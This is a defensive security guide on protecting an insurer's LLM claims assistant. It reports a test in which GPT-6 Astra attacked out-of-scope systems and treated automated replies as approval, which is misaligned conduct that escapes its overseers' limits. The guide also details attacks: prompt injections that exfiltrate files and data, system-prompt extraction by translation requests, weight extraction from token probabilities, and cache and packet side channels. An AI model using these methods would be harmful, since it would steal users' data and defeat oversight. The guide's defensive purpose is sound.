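Claude Cowork is an Anthropic product that works on files in a folder on the user's computer. It runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can reach only approved internet domains. In January 2026, two days after Cowork was released as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could still steal files through prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* describes the attack.

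The user adds a document that appears to contain instructions for a useful task but also has hidden text in tiny white letters. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder, the hidden text leads the model to upload the largest file it can find to Anthropic's file service, using the attacker's API key. The file arrives in the attacker's account. The virtual machine permits this because Anthropic's domain is on the approved list, and nobody has to confirm the upload.

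PromptArmor first demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model at the time, but a similar attack also worked on Opus 4.5, its most capable. PromptArmor says that another researcher had already reported the underlying flaw in Anthropic's chat product, and that Anthropic acknowledged the flaw but did not fix it.

The security company Radware discovered ZombieAgent, a vulnerability affecting ChatGPT's connections to services such as Gmail. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* lists four ways to exploit it. Hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT send out data before the user saw the message. Hidden text in a file could do so after the user uploaded it. The text could also store instructions in ChatGPT's memory, or spread to other people through the connected inbox. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025.

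ZombieAgent also used complete web addresses that the attacker had written in advance. These get around a rule that forbids the model to add data to an address, because the model can leak data by which address it opens. If each of ten addresses stood for a digit, the model could leak an eight-digit claim number in eight requests. The insurer should therefore not let the assistant open any address it finds in emails or documents, even if the assistant can't change the address.

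Some versions of ZombieAgent ran on OpenAI's servers, as ShadowLeak did. When the provider operates a connection, the customer can only limit what that connection may read and do, or leave it off.

### Why a list of domains isn't enough

In the Cowork attack, the domain was approved but the account belonged to the attacker. Allowing only an approved account on that domain would have stopped the upload, but it would not stop every leak.

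| What the outbound rule fixes | What can still get out |
|---|---|
| Domain | A file uploaded to the attacker's account on an approved service, as in Claude Cowork |
| Domain and account | Data copied to a place in the customer's own account that outsiders can see, as in the Gemini calendar attack |
| Domain, account and operation | An allowed email to the wrong person |
| Domain, account, operation and recipient | Too much information, or false information, sent to the right person |

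A simple firewall can't enforce most of these rules because it can read the domain a request is going to, but not the key that identifies the account, which is encrypted. The insurer should send outbound requests through a proxy, a program that receives each request and makes a new one on the assistant's behalf. The proxy should discard any credential in the original request and attach the insurer's own, so that a key hidden in an invoice would have no effect.

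MCP's July revision makes it easier to restrict which operations are allowed. Each web request must now carry the type of call and the name of the tool in headers, which are short labels outside the main message. A proxy can allow "search documents" and refuse "delete document" without reading the main message. Servers must reject a request whose headers don't match its contents, and the headers are reliable only if the server makes this check. The recipient is normally in the main message, but a server can specify arguments to be copied into headers too.

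The proxy should also block addresses inside the insurer's own network, unless a tool needs them. During login, an MCP client fetches web addresses that the server supplies. A malicious server could send the client to an internal service that gives cloud credentials to any program inside the network that requests them. MCP's security guide recommends checking redirects as well, since an ordinary-looking address can forward the client to an internal one.

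### Permissions for the claims assistant

The table below turns these rules into limits for each tool. It assumes the redesigned assistant with its separate reader model.

| Tool | Reading | Writing | Recipient | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open claim | The one claim linked to the login, without staff notes | None | The logged-in claimant | None |
| Read document | The file just uploaded | Document type, invoice number, date and amount | The software that checks the claim | A claims handler if the amount looks wrong |
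| Send email | The list of missing documents | One message from a fixed template | The verified address in the claim record | A claims handler for any attachment or recently changed address |
| Add note | None | One note made from set phrases; no editing or deleting | Claims handlers | None |
| Change contact details | The current details | A request that waits for approval | Claims handlers | Always, after checking with the claimant through the old address |
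| Make payment | No access | No access | None | Staff pay claims in a separate system |
| Open web address | No access | No access | None | Not available |

Payments are absent from the assistant's tools because no claimant's question requires one.

Staff should test the limits in the table without going through the model. A tester can use one of the assistant's tokens to request another person's claim, send an email to an outside address, or delete a note. The claims system and the email code should refuse each time. If the tester only asked the assistant to do these things, the model might refuse, and the tester wouldn't notice that the limit behind it was missing.

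### When the model exceeds its task

These limits also matter when nobody is attacking. Before the public release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in a simulated security exercise. AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that it attacked software outside the exercise more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It completed a supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

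AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission. Because GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked after asking, a model's habit of asking permission is poor evidence that it will stay within its task.

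The percentages don't carry over to an insurer's assistant. AISI had switched off the filters designed to block such attacks, the task was about hacking, and signs of a simulation may have changed the model's behavior. The claims assistant would probably overstep in more ordinary ways. If a claim record had no email address, for example, the model might search the claimant's older claims for one or use the plumber's address from an invoice. A token limited to one claim would prevent the search, and the code that sends email would reject the plumber's address.

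The automated replies matter more for the insurer, because its claims handlers' mailboxes send them when the handlers are on holiday. Approval should therefore come from a button that a logged-in handler presses, and the software that carries out the action should check directly that the button was pressed. If nobody presses it within a day, the request should expire.

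## Checking what the interface reveals and what the provider serves

A hosted model can reveal information in ordinary use even when its tools are limited. An outsider may learn something from the text of a reply, the probabilities returned with it, the time it took, or the size of the encrypted packets that carried it. But the interface reveals too little for the insurer to confirm which model the provider used to answer or how many tokens it used.

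### Secrets in the system prompt

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports on Nevan, a project that tested 363 models. All were available on 6 October 2026 through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get the model to repeat the code. A reply counted as a leak only if it contained an exact copy.

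The agent got the code from 296 models, or 82%. It failed on 50, and the other 17 were unsuitable for the test, for example because they produced only audio. Most of the leaks took little skill. A single request to translate the instructions into French worked on 116 models, and a request to rewrite them in simpler English worked on 67 more. The researchers tried French first, so the result doesn't show that French works better than other languages.

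The models that resisted include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 leaked. Late in the project, the agent held about 2,700 more conversations, mostly with models that had resisted, and got the code from only one. The newest models therefore seem to guard their prompts better. But Serpa and colleagues point out that a different technique might succeed, and that the code they used had no meaning. A model might guard a string more carefully if the prompt called it a password.

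Even so, passwords, API keys and access rules such as "show staff notes only to people who work in claims" don't belong in a system prompt. A claimant who extracts that rule learns to say they work in claims, and even one who hasn't seen it might persuade the model to ignore it. The insurer should also leave out figures it wouldn't publish, such as the amount below which it pays without an inspection. The claims software can apply that threshold without giving it to the model.

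### Token probabilities that exposed part of a model

Some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used these probabilities to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20.

A model's last layer turns an internal state of *h* numbers into a score for every token the model knows:

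`scores = W × state`

*W* is the layer's table of weights. The model may know 100,000 tokens, while *h*, the model's width, is usually a few thousand. The attack used this difference in size:

1. **Recover all the scores for one prompt.** The interface returned only the top five tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers pushed four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token, and then subtracted the bonus. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave every score relative to the reference.
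2. **Repeat with more than *h* prompts.** This produces thousands of long lists of scores.
3. **Count how many lists are independent.** Every list comes from only *h* numbers, so after *h* lists each new one is a combination of earlier ones. With a public test model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, which was the model's width.
4. **Calculate the weights.** The calculation that gives the count also gives *W*, except that an unknown *h* × *h* matrix still mixes its columns.

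Extracting the full layer cost about $4 for the ada model and $12 for babbage. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting their full layers would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the widths.

OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond one layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer it recovers.

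The weights belong to the provider, so the insurer had little to lose directly. But the insurer could use token probabilities to compare a tuned model with the original. A provider that withholds these probabilities to protect its weights makes that check harder. If the provider does return the probabilities, the insurer's website shouldn't pass them on to claimants. Zhou and colleagues cite work that reconstructed prompts from next-token probabilities alone.

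### Response times that reveal a shared cache

Serving software stores results to reuse for prompts with the same opening, and this cache can also reveal what a customer sent. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), serving engines look up these results by the prompt's tokens, regardless of who sent it. If two customers share a cache, one can infer from an unusually fast reply that the other recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

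Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for such caches at 17 providers in September and October 2024. Their test for sharing between customers worked like this:

1. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters between one and 25 times.
2. A second account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time until the first token arrived.
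3. The researchers also timed new random prompts, which no cache could contain.
4. They collected 250 timings of each kind and checked whether the difference was too large to be chance.

The researchers found caching at eight providers, and at seven of these, unrelated customers shared a cache. For the chat models tested, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only among users in the same organisation, as their documentation said. An OpenAI model that converts text into numbers for searching shared its cache among all customers, but OpenAI fixed this before publication. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, so the figure of seven describes services in 2024, not today.

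Gu and colleagues could confirm a guess about someone's prompt but couldn't read an unknown prompt. A single wrong token breaks the match, and each guess also enters the cache, which distorts later measurements.

A gateway that sends many customers' requests through one credential can undo the provider's separation of caches, because the provider treats them all as the same customer. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Anthropic by workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. The researchers tested five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM. None gave each customer a separate credential by default, and with a shared credential all five let one test customer detect another's prompt at both providers.

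This test required no timing because providers now report how many input tokens came from the cache. On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight hidden words in order. Each word came from a known list of four, so this is still far from reading a medical letter, but it shows that the obstacles Gu and colleagues met can sometimes be overcome.

The insurer's gateway serves only the insurer, so strangers don't share its cache. An employee with access to another application in the same organisation could still test whether someone had recently processed a particular document. Separate workspaces would prevent this at Anthropic, but at OpenAI the insurer would need a separate organisation. The insurer can also remove the cached-token count from anything it returns to claimants.

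### Packet sizes that reveal the topic

Encryption hides the words of a reply but not its length:

`encrypted size = original size + a small constant`

Many assistants stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so someone watching the network can work out each token's length from the size of its packet. In a 2024 study that Zhou and colleagues summarise, a model trained on such lengths reconstructed 29% of the replies from commercial assistants and inferred the topic of 55%. Grouping several tokens into one packet hides their individual lengths, but *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that the overall traffic pattern can still reveal what the user asked about.

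The two Microsoft researchers asked 28 hosted models whether money laundering is legal, sending 100 versions of the question 100 times each and mixing in up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded only the sizes and timing of the packets, and trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering questions from that data. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a scale where 100% means perfect separation. Google's Gemini models scored 82–84% and Amazon's Nova models 71–78%, perhaps because these services group more tokens together.

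McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5–20% of the conversations on a target topic without any false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned that topic. Their data can't really support such a low false positive rate. Even if the classifier had flagged none of 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false positive rate could be around 1 in 3,900. The observer would then get two or three false alarms for every 10,000 ordinary conversations and would usually miss the one conversation on the target topic.

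After the researchers reported the problem, providers introduced initial countermeasures. Adding random padding, grouping tokens and sending dummy packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely.

The insurer can turn off streaming between its gateway and the provider, and between its website and the claimant. Claimants would wait a few seconds longer and then receive the whole reply at once. An observer could still see the reply's total length and the delay, so the website could also pad its replies to a few standard sizes.

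### Testing whether the right model answered

A provider or reseller can save money by answering with a smaller model or a compressed copy of the requested model. A customer can't detect this from a single reply, because a model often gives different answers to the same question. Model equality testing, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, compares a sample of answers from the provider's interface with a sample from reference weights, a trusted copy of the model that the customer or an auditor runs.

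Both samples use the same prompts and settings. The test measures how similar the answers are as strings of text, and combines the averages in a score called the maximum mean discrepancy:

`score² = similarity within sample A + similarity within sample B − 2 × similarity between A and B`

If the same model produced both samples, answers from different samples should resemble each other as much as answers from the same sample, and the score will be close to zero. The score is higher if the models differ. To judge whether a score is too high to be chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and compare the original score with the shuffled ones. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model about 77% of the time.

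In mid-2024, the method's developers audited nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. Of the 31 endpoints (each one model at one company), 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A difference doesn't prove fraud, since a company may have compressed the model to make it faster or misconfigured it. Zhou and colleagues, whose search ran to June 2026, report no newer count of this kind. The audit shows that endpoints can differ from what companies advertise, but not how often they do now.

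The insurer can't run this test on its own assistant because it has no copy of the weights for either the provider's base model or the version tuned on its letters. It can only compare the assistant's current answers with earlier ones. For example, it could collect ten answers to each of 50 prompts when it releases the model and repeat this every week. These 500 requests would be less than 0.4% of its weekly traffic. It should spread them over busy and quiet hours and make them look like normal requests, in case the provider treats obvious tests differently.

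This comparison can reveal that the model has changed, but not whether the original model was the right one. If the provider had used a cheaper model from the first day, the answers would match every week.

A reseller is easier to check because the customer can buy a small amount of access from the model's original provider and use those answers as the reference sample, provided the customer trusts that provider. Fingerprinting is a rougher check. Zhou and colleagues cite LLMmap, a tool that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight questions. Its developers presented it as a way for attackers to identify a model, but a customer could use it to notice a crude substitution.

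### Paying for hidden tokens

The bill could be wrong even if the answers match perfectly. Providers often charge for a reasoning model's intermediate tokens without showing them. According to Zhou and colleagues, these hidden tokens often outnumber the visible ones by more than ten to one.

Suppose the provider bills the insurer for 1,000 output tokens per request, of which 900 are hidden. If the model produced only 750 hidden tokens, the insurer would pay for 150 tokens that the model never generated. At 20,000 requests a day and $20 per million tokens, the overcharge would be $60 a day, or almost $22,000 a year. The answers would be the same, so an equality test would not detect the overcharge.

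The provider could also charge for tokens that the model did produce but that weren't needed. The count would then be accurate, and the customer would have to show that the extra reasoning was unnecessary without being able to read it.

The insurer can count the visible tokens and track how many hidden ones the provider bills for each type of request. A sudden increase is worth investigating, but it wouldn't prove overcharging. Claimants may have started asking harder questions, or someone may have hidden a long puzzle in an invoice.

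### Who can fix each problem

| Problem | What the customer can do alone | What to ask for in the contract | What only the provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt leaks | Keep secrets and access rules out of it | Notice before a model change, so that the customer can retest | Train the model to protect its instructions better |
| Token probabilities reveal weights or prompts | Remove them from replies to users | Continued access to those the customer needs for testing | Refuse requests that combine them with score bonuses |
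| Customers share a cache | Use separate workspaces; hide cached-token counts | A written statement of who shares each cache | Separate the caches |
| Packet sizes reveal topics | Turn off streaming; pad its own website's replies | A commitment to pad streamed replies | Pad or group tokens on its own connection |
| A different model answers | Compare answers over time or with another supplier | The exact version, any compression, and notice of changes | Prove which model ran |
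| The bill overstates hidden tokens | Set token limits and watch for changes | Separate counts for each request and an independent audit of the meter | Provide evidence that others can check |

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act and OWASP's 2025 list, and found that none requires providers to let customers verify which model ran or how many tokens it used. This makes the contract important. A promise in it gives the insurer a basis for a refund or an inspection if its weekly comparison finds a change, though the promise doesn't make either fact visible.

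Each of a provider's technical options has a drawback. *Mirage* (2026) explains that delaying replies hides a cache completely only if every cached reply is about as slow as the slowest uncached ones. Separate caches avoid the delay but lose the savings from text that customers have in common. Sun and colleagues estimate that a provider or gateway could keep most of the savings by sharing only the public opening of each prompt, at an added cost of 1.7–2.5%.

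A provider could prove which model ran by using chips that protect data from the machine's operator and produce a signed record of the software they loaded. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, this protection slowed most language-model requests by less than 7%. Mathematical proofs would give a stronger guarantee, but one method needed up to 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving one day of the claims assistant's requests one after another could take 208 days.

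A research system called CoIn audits hidden tokens by having the provider commit to a fingerprint of each one. A checker can then confirm the count and look for invented reasoning. In its developers' tests, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of false reports. The provider has to agree to run CoIn, and CoIn can't confirm that the tokens came from the model the customer is paying for.

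## Recording what crosses each boundary

The insurer can't inspect the provider's machines, so after an attack it will depend mainly on its own records. Many of these will exist only if someone turned on logging beforehand. The insurer can't record traffic from an application it doesn't know about, so it should start by finding every use of a hosted model in the company.

### Finding what nobody approved

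Suppose the motor insurance team has built a letter-writing tool with an API key bought on a company card, and a manager has connected an AI note-taker to her mailbox. Neither tool uses the gateway. Four kinds of record could reveal them, though each has gaps.

- **Bills.** Finance staff can search card payments, expense claims and cloud invoices for model providers. They won't find free accounts, or AI features inside software the company already buys.
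- **Identity records.** The company's login system normally lists the outside applications that employees have allowed to read their email or files. This is the best place to look for connectors, but it won't include an account that someone opened with a private email address.
- **Network records.** If only the gateway is supposed to call model providers, any other machine that contacts one needs an explanation. Employees' own phones and home connections won't appear.
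- **Code.** Staff can search repositories and the compiled website for providers' software libraries, model names and keys. They may miss a script that someone keeps on a laptop.

Staff should then list the projects, keys, tuned models and training jobs in every provider account they find. For Bedrock, AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* includes a query that ranks callers by the tokens they used. The query works only where logging is on, and the customer must enable logging separately for each account and Region (a geographic group of data centres). It would miss an unapproved project in a Region where logging is off.

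The provider's bill can also reveal use of a known account that the gateway didn't record. If the gateway recorded 20 million output tokens yesterday and the provider billed for 23 million, the extra 3 million may have come from requests that bypassed the gateway. The two systems may also count hidden reasoning tokens differently.

When staff find an unapproved tool, they should normally move it behind the gateway instead of just banning it. After a ban, employees who need the tool might switch to their phones, where the company has no records.

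### What the insurer can record, and where

Prompt logs contain the text an application sends to a model and the text it gets back. On Bedrock they are off by default. Once a customer enables them, each record also includes the time, the model, the calling identity, and the token counts.

Even then, the log covers only calls through Bedrock's `bedrock-runtime` endpoint. AWS notes that the same kinds of call through another endpoint, `bedrock-mantle`, don't currently appear. AWS also puts requests or answers over 100 KB into a storage bucket, so a customer that sets up only the smaller text log could have no record of a long document that contained an injection.

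If every request goes through a gateway, the calling identity is always the gateway's account, so AWS's 20,000 daily records would not identify any claimants. The insurer can fix this by attaching its own request number in a field that AWS provides for labels. That field is the only part of the record that the caller supplies, so a faulty or compromised gateway could fill it in wrongly.

Administrative audit logs record changes to keys, permissions and settings, and the large cloud providers usually keep them without any setup. AWS and Microsoft Azure have long kept them for 90 days by default and Google Cloud for 400 days, but the insurer should check the current periods and export any logs it needs to keep longer.

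These logs can miss changes to the files used for fine-tuning. AWS and Google Cloud treat replacing a file in a storage bucket as data access rather than an administrative change, and the customer normally has to turn on a separate log to record it. Without that log, someone could replace the approved training letters just before the provider reads them, and the insurer would have no record of who did it.

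| Where data or commands cross | What to record | Who holds it | On by default? | How long | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question enters the context | Login, question, and whether the user typed it or followed a link | Insurer | No; developers add it | Insurer decides | Who is really using the login |
| Document enters the context | Hash, uploader, extracted fields | Insurer | No; developers add it | Insurer decides | Who really wrote it |
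| Gateway calls the provider | Application, model, tokens, request and answer | Insurer, in its gateway or cloud account | Bedrock's prompt log is off; gateways vary | Insurer decides | Calls that bypass the gateway or use an unlogged endpoint |
| Tool call reaches records or email | Arguments, account, decision, recipient | Claims and email systems | Varies | Insurer decides | What an outside tool server does next |
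| Staff change keys, permissions or log settings | Who changed what, and when | Cloud company, for the customer to read | Usually on in large clouds | 90 days on AWS and Azure, 400 on Google Cloud | Access to stored data, without a separate log |
| Letters become a tuned model | File hash, approver, job number, model version | Insurer and provider | OpenAI keeps job records | At OpenAI, until the customer deletes them | Which letter caused a behaviour |
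| Provider runs the model | Abuse checks, staff access, who shares the chips or cache | Provider | Provider decides | Up to 30 days for OpenAI's abuse logs | Almost all of it, to the customer |

The insurer should copy fine-tuning records out of the provider's account as each job finishes, since someone with a stolen key might be able to delete them.

An intruder may also turn off the logs. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* notes that a single command can delete Bedrock's logging configuration or redirect the records to a bucket the attacker controls. The insurer should keep a copy of the logs in a separate account that the gateway's administrators can't change. It should also send a harmless test request every hour and check that a record arrives, because an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry,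 2026).

### How a trace connects the records

Separate logs may show that the gateway called a model at 2:02 p.m. and that the email system sent a message a few seconds later, but not that the call led to the message. On a busy day, dozens of requests might overlap. A trace solves this by linking every step of one request.

The application gives each new request a trace number. For each step, called a span, the program running it records the trace number, the span's own number, the number of the span that started it, and the start and end times. When the application calls another program, it passes the trace number along, and that program adds its own spans. For tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the trace number has an agreed place in a message's `_meta` field. The trace breaks wherever a program drops the number, and an outside supplier that receives it may still keep its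 own records private.

OpenTelemetry is an open project that provides common software and formats for such records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines names for the information about a model call, so that different monitoring products can read it in the same way. Some of the fields are useful for security:

- `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` hold the model the application asked for and the one that answered. The provider supplies the second name, so it can expose an accidental switch but not a dishonest one.
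- `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` hold the token counts.
- `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` lists the documents a search returned, each with an identifier and a relevance score.
- `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` hold what went into a tool and what came out. Both are off unless the customer turns them on.

The conventions for model calls, searches and tool calls list no field for a document's author or for an authorisation decision, so the insurer would have to add both. These are probably the most important facts after an injection, because they show whose text reached the model and which check allowed the action.

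The names may still change. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the repository still labelled them "Development" and had no official release by 21 August. An abstract for an October talk at Open Source Summit Europe (2026) describes the field as fragmented, with several tools using incompatible names for the same things. The insurer should record which version of the conventions it uses and inspect the raw output of any product it buys, because a query for an old field name would find nothing.

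A trace can also carry the user's identity. A proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running AI agents on the Kubernetes server software, would include an identifier for the person who delegated authority to the agent. The insurer should use a code for this identifier instead of a claimant's name, because outside services might also receive it. Like an MCP handle, the identifier doesn't prove who is making the request, so the claims system should still rely on the access token.

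### The burst-pipe claim as a trace

The trace below follows the plumber's £4,800 invoice for a £480 repair through the redesigned assistant. All the steps share one trace number and the user code C-5518.

| Step | Content and origin | Authorisation decision | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive question | C-5518 typed it in the chat field | Login valid | Application |
| Open claim | Argument: claim 48213. Staff wrote the record, except for the claimant's description of the damage | Claims system allowed it because the token covers this claim | Application |
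| Receive document | PDF invoice with its hash. C-5518 uploaded it; the named plumber is unverified | File type allowed | Document store |
| Run reader model | Version claims-v3, requested and reported; 1,850 input and 60 output tokens | Gateway accepted the application's credential | Provider |
| Check details | Invoice number, date, £4,800; the claimant had estimated £500 | Amount held for review | Claims handler |
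| Send email | Arguments: claim 48213 and the template for missing documents | Email code allowed it because the address was verified and unchanged | Address in the claim record |
| Show reply | Claim status and list of missing documents | Session still valid | C-5518's browser |

If the claimant later complains about a delay, staff can see that the amount caused it and which file the amount came from. To find the source of the wrong figure, they still need the original invoice, and they can use the hash to check that they have the right one.

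Staff should record refused actions as carefully as successful ones. If the reader returns a sentence instead of an amount and the software rejects it, no harm follows, but the rejection might be the only sign that someone is testing the assistant.

When the model chooses the arguments, the trace should hold both the call the model generated and the action the software took. If the model generated a call to email the plumber but the email code sent the message to the claimant, a record of the sent message alone would look normal.

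### Reprompt and the missing instructions

A prompt log would leave out most of this trace, and it can also leave out most of an attack. In January 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot Personal. It started when a user clicked a genuine Microsoft link whose address contained a question, which Copilot ran as though the user had typed it.

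Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) reports that the text led Copilot to open a page on the attacker's server. The page contained an instruction to put some private information into another web address and open it. When Copilot did so, the server sent a further instruction. In the demonstration, the server obtained the user's location and a summary of the last conversation. It could choose each instruction based on earlier answers. A safeguard against leaks applied only to the first web request for an action, so the attack had Copilot make each web request twice.

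The records that someone might have kept differ greatly in what they would have revealed:

| Record | What an investigator would learn |
|---|---|
| First prompt | That Copilot had instructions to contact an unfamiliar server |
| Pages Copilot opened | The later instructions |
| Web addresses Copilot requested | The stolen information itself |

The first prompt was therefore grounds for suspicion, but it did not show what the attacker took. The outgoing addresses would have shown that. The theft continued after the user closed the chat, so the requests probably came from Microsoft's servers, where neither the user nor an employer could have logged them.

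Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and The Hacker News reports that it didn't affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Neither Varonis nor The Hacker News describes real attackers exploiting it.

The claims assistant can't open web addresses, but an attacker's instructions could still reach it in pieces, for example across two uploaded files. Its trace should therefore include every text that entered the context, or at least a reference to each one. The insurer should also record whether a question came from the chat field or a link. Otherwise, if a stranger wrote the question in a link, the records would attribute it to the claimant.

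### Do gateways miss tool calls?

Rein Security, which promotes monitoring agents while they run, argues that a gateway can't observe an agent's internal tool calls, the content it retrieves or the order of its actions. Its evidence comes from a retailer's shopping assistant. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports Rein's account, but the retailer is unnamed, so outsiders can't easily check it.

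According to Rein, the assistant's product comparison feature could load text from outside websites. Its chat window filtered out requests unrelated to shopping, but the ordinary search box reached the same system with less filtering. The researchers say they used these weaknesses to obtain internal prompts and tool details, and finally to run their own code in the assistant's backend. Rein says it told the retailer on 13 March 2026, and that the flaws remained on 16 July.

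Rein's general statement is too broad. In the original claims assistant, the model's request to open a record passes through the gateway as part of its answer. The application then sends the record back to the model through the same gateway. In an OpenTelemetry example, a single model request contains a user's question about the weather, the resulting tool call with its arguments, and the tool's result. A gateway that keeps complete requests and answers would therefore record all three.

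The gateway records only what the model requested and what the application reported back. It doesn't record which access token the application used, whether the claims system checked that token, or whether the email code changed the recipient. It normally doesn't record calls the tool made to other services either. For tools that run on the provider's machines, the gateway gets at most the results the provider chooses to return.

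Rein's claim fits the redesigned assistant much better. In that design, the application opens the insurance claim and sends the email without a request from the model, so only the reader's work on the invoice passes through the gateway. The redesign makes the assistant safer but the gateway's log less complete, so the insurer also needs records from the application, the claims system and the email system.

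The same applies if Rein's researchers did run code in the retailer's backend. That code would not have needed to call the model again, so even a complete gateway log might have ended just before the most serious part of the attack.

MCP servers need to supply some of these missing records. The monitoring company groundcover reports that MCP has deprecated its own log format in favour of ordinary monitoring tools. This should make it easier to put a tool's records in the same trace as the rest of the request.

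### How much text to keep

A full record of every prompt and answer makes an investigation easier, but it also creates a second collection of medical letters, bank details and anything else claimants upload. OpenTelemetry advises software makers not to capture this text by default. It says customers who want to keep the text can put it directly in the trace, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the trace. It recommends separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes.

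Some products capture text by default, despite the advice against it. According to LiteLLM's *OpenTelemetry v1*, the gateway has put requests and responses in the main span by default since version 1.81.0. An engineer who connects it to a monitoring service just to measure delays could inadvertently send claimants' medical letters to that service. The insurer should test this with an invented claim before it connects anything.

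The insurer has several ways to reduce the risk, and they work best on different parts of the record.

**Redaction** removes names, account numbers and secrets before storage. It can miss details, such as an unusual illness, and may remove hidden text that an investigator needs. It is most useful for passwords and API keys, because investigators never need a working copy. If the software finds a key in a prompt, staff should also revoke it.

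**Hashing** lets staff check whether the same file appeared in two requests without keeping the file in the log, but it can't show that two files are nearly identical. It also protects short values badly. An ordinary computer could hash all 100 million possible eight-digit policy numbers within minutes to find the match. The insurer should use a keyed hash, which also requires a secret value to compute, and store that secret away from the logs.

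**Sampling** keeps traces of only some requests, which is adequate for measuring delays but poor for security. If the insurer kept a random 1% of its traces, it would have a 1% chance of keeping an attack made in a single request, and less than a 10% chance of keeping any part of an attack spread over ten. Sampling may not reduce the amount of stored text either. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, software that uploads text to separate storage should do so even for requests that the sample leaves out.

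**Restricted storage** keeps the original text but limits who can read it. The insurer could require two people to approve access and could log each time someone opens a file. An intruder would still find everything in one place, so this method needs a short retention period.

For the claims assistant, the insurer could keep the steps and decisions of every request but much less of the text. At seven steps per request and 1 KB per step, a year's records would take up about 51 GB, which is cheap to store. If each request included a 2 MB document, a second copy of every document would take up almost 15 TB a year. The claim files already contain the originals, so the insurer needs to record only their hashes and references in the trace.

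The insurer might keep the text of questions and answers in restricted storage for 30 days, and longer only if the software refused an action or staff flagged the request. Someone who discovered an attack after 45 days could still see which claims the assistant opened and where its emails went, but perhaps not the exact words that caused the problem. Keeping each text in one place also makes it easier to erase a claimant's personal data on request, since staff don't have to search four monitoring products for copies.

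### Zero retention and the EU AI Act

A zero-retention contract protects claimants if someone breaks into the provider, but it may also leave the provider with no text to help with an investigation. The insurer's own log could be the only copy.

Such a contract doesn't cover the insurer's own systems or its other suppliers. For example, the gateway might send the same prompts, including claimants' data, to a monitoring company that keeps them for a year. The insurer should check that company's retention period, and its own promises to claimants, before describing its service as "zero retention". The 8,000 training letters may also fall outside the contract, as they would at OpenAI.

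The law may set a minimum period for keeping logs. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period. The EU postponed the rules in July 2026, so the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

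That list includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. An assistant that answers questions about burst pipes is probably outside it, but the insurer's lawyers should check again if it starts to influence who gets cover or what they pay. If the duty did apply, a 30-day limit on every record would be too short. The Act doesn't explicitly require the logs to contain every prompt in full, so the insurer could probably keep the steps and decisions for six months and delete most of the text earlier.

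## Detecting an attack and reconstructing it

The insurer's traces cover 20,000 requests a day and staff can read only a few, so they need rules that pick out likely attacks. How well a rule works depends on how common attacks are.

### How often planted instructions turn up

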